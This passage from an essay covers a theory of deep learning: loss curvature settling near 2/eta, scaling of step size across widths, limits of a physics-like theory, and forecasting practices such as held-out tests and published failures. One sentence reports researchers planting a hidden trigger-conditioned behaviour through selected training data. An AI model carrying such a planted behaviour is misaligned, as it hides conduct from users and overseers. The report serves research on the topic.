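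$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta s w = (1-\eta s)\,w$$

With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so the weight swings from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5 and the swings grow without limit. The swings grow when the curvature $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 for this step size $\eta$.

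When researchers train typical networks on the full dataset at every step, the greatest curvature of the loss rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then hovers there. Researchers later explained that training does not blow up at this boundary because the curvature varies from place to place in a real network, and the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, where the swings shrink. A researcher who knows only the step size can therefore predict where the curvature will settle, for networks of quite different designs.

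Other regularities already save money. Large models need a well-chosen step size, which is expensive to find by trial and error at full scale. In a network set up the usual way, the best value changes with the network's width, but theorists found a way of scaling the settings that keeps it nearly constant, so developers can tune a small model and use the same value for a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory strictly covers only networks of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

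They also point to similarities between networks with different designs and training. For example, two image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. If many different systems end up alike, the explanation should depend only on what they have in common, so it would be simpler than a full account of any one of them.

Some researchers expect a mature theory to predict the course of training and the network's internal representations, final weights and performance. They list ten problems they hope to see solved within a decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the network's design before training anything, which no current theory can do reliably in realistic settings. Another is to define exactly what a "feature" is, which would help people who use sparse autoencoders.

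Simon and colleagues concede that their theory would describe averages and leave out most of the detail, and that it would fail for many small or specially constructed networks. They accept that most large-scale quantities, as far as anyone can tell, follow no simple law, and that a theory of language models will take considerable time. The theory would also be too low-level to explain what a network's internal states mean. They compare it to physics, the study of circuits and features to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Their theory is the furthest of the three from the behaviour that most people worry about.

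### Detail that comes from the data

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a compact theory of behaviour will follow. A theory of photographic film explains how film responds to light, but it can't be used to work out who is in the picture. Krakauer and colleagues class trained networks as systems that take in structure from a complicated environment, and most of what a language model does depends on its training text. For example, researchers made a model answer in German, but only to Michael, by choosing which lists of numbers to include in its training data, and predicting that behaviour would require knowing the lists.

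Simon and colleagues reply that we also need a theory of data, and that natural data are less arbitrary than they look. Word frequencies follow nearly the same law in many languages. Images and sounds have similar statistical patterns at different scales, and images and text have parts made of smaller parts. Models often seem to learn from a small set of such statistics, so a theory might need only those statistics rather than every document.

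I find the sceptic's answer to this strong where forecasts concern a particular model.

Shared statistics explain what models have in common, but the owner of a support agent wants to know how hers will differ from others. For example, a set of polite emails can follow the same law of word frequency as a set of rude ones. The evidence that networks converge is also not fully settled, since Simon and colleagues note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

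The best evidence for compactness may come from outside the theory. The forecaster that predicts whether single answers will be right reduces each question to 19 numbers, and Zhou and colleagues report in their preprint that six of them predict nearly as well. So a short description can capture much of what decides whether an answer will be right, even though the model took in an enormous amount of detail. Nobody has shown that a short description can also predict what a model will do when no answer is simply right, and the side effects of fine-tuning suggest that this will be harder.

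### Practices that expose expectations

Withholding whole tasks for testing is one of several practices that make it harder for researchers to see what they expect to see. Some of these practices have already caught errors in AI research. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama forecaster looked as good as the one based on rated demands, so a team that tested only on those tasks could have justified choosing either. Only the withheld tasks and benchmarks showed that the Llama forecaster had relied more on features that don't carry over. Training it also took 300 hours on a specialised chip for each model, compared with four seconds on a laptop processor for the other forecaster.

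Recording predictions before the result is known guards against hindsight bias. If the 25 experts had only read the published results, many would probably have found them unsurprising. Because they predicted first, we know that their majority vote did no better than chance. The researchers who forecast how far habits would spread from one prompt to others also took their measurements before training, so the correlation they found is more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards.

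People can also commit in advance to how they would interpret a result. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much they would expect AI progress to speed up given various hypothetical results on tests of AI research ability. If one of those results occurs, participants can't change their interpretation of it without contradicting their earlier answers. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, but the method would work with more.

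Publishing failures matters because forecasters learn from published results. Suppose 20 teams try a new training method, it helps three of them, and only those three publish. A reader would expect the method to work nearly every time, when the true rate is 15 per cent. Wen and colleagues reported two plausible ideas that failed, so anyone building a similar system can now skip them. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning left its accuracy at about 48 per cent. In a smaller test, giving it only the abstracts of related papers lowered its accuracy from 42 to 39 per cent, while summaries of whole papers raised it to 53. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, past experiments improved forecasts, which suggests that fuller records would too.

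These cases show that the practices catch mistakes. Finding out whether research groups that adopt them go on to make better forecasts would require a comparison between groups.

Rival teams are harder to organise. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. A question that takes a century to resolve can't settle their dispute within their lifetimes, so rival teams also need questions that can be answered sooner.

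The dispute over a theory of deep learning could be used to test predictions made in advance. Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents of scaling laws as a decisive test of any theory that claims to explain them. Sceptics could choose a dataset, and theorists could publish their predicted exponents before anyone trains a model on it. To test predictions of behaviour, both sides could read a fine-tuning dataset that is new to them and write down how training on it will change a model's behaviour on subjects the dataset doesn't cover.
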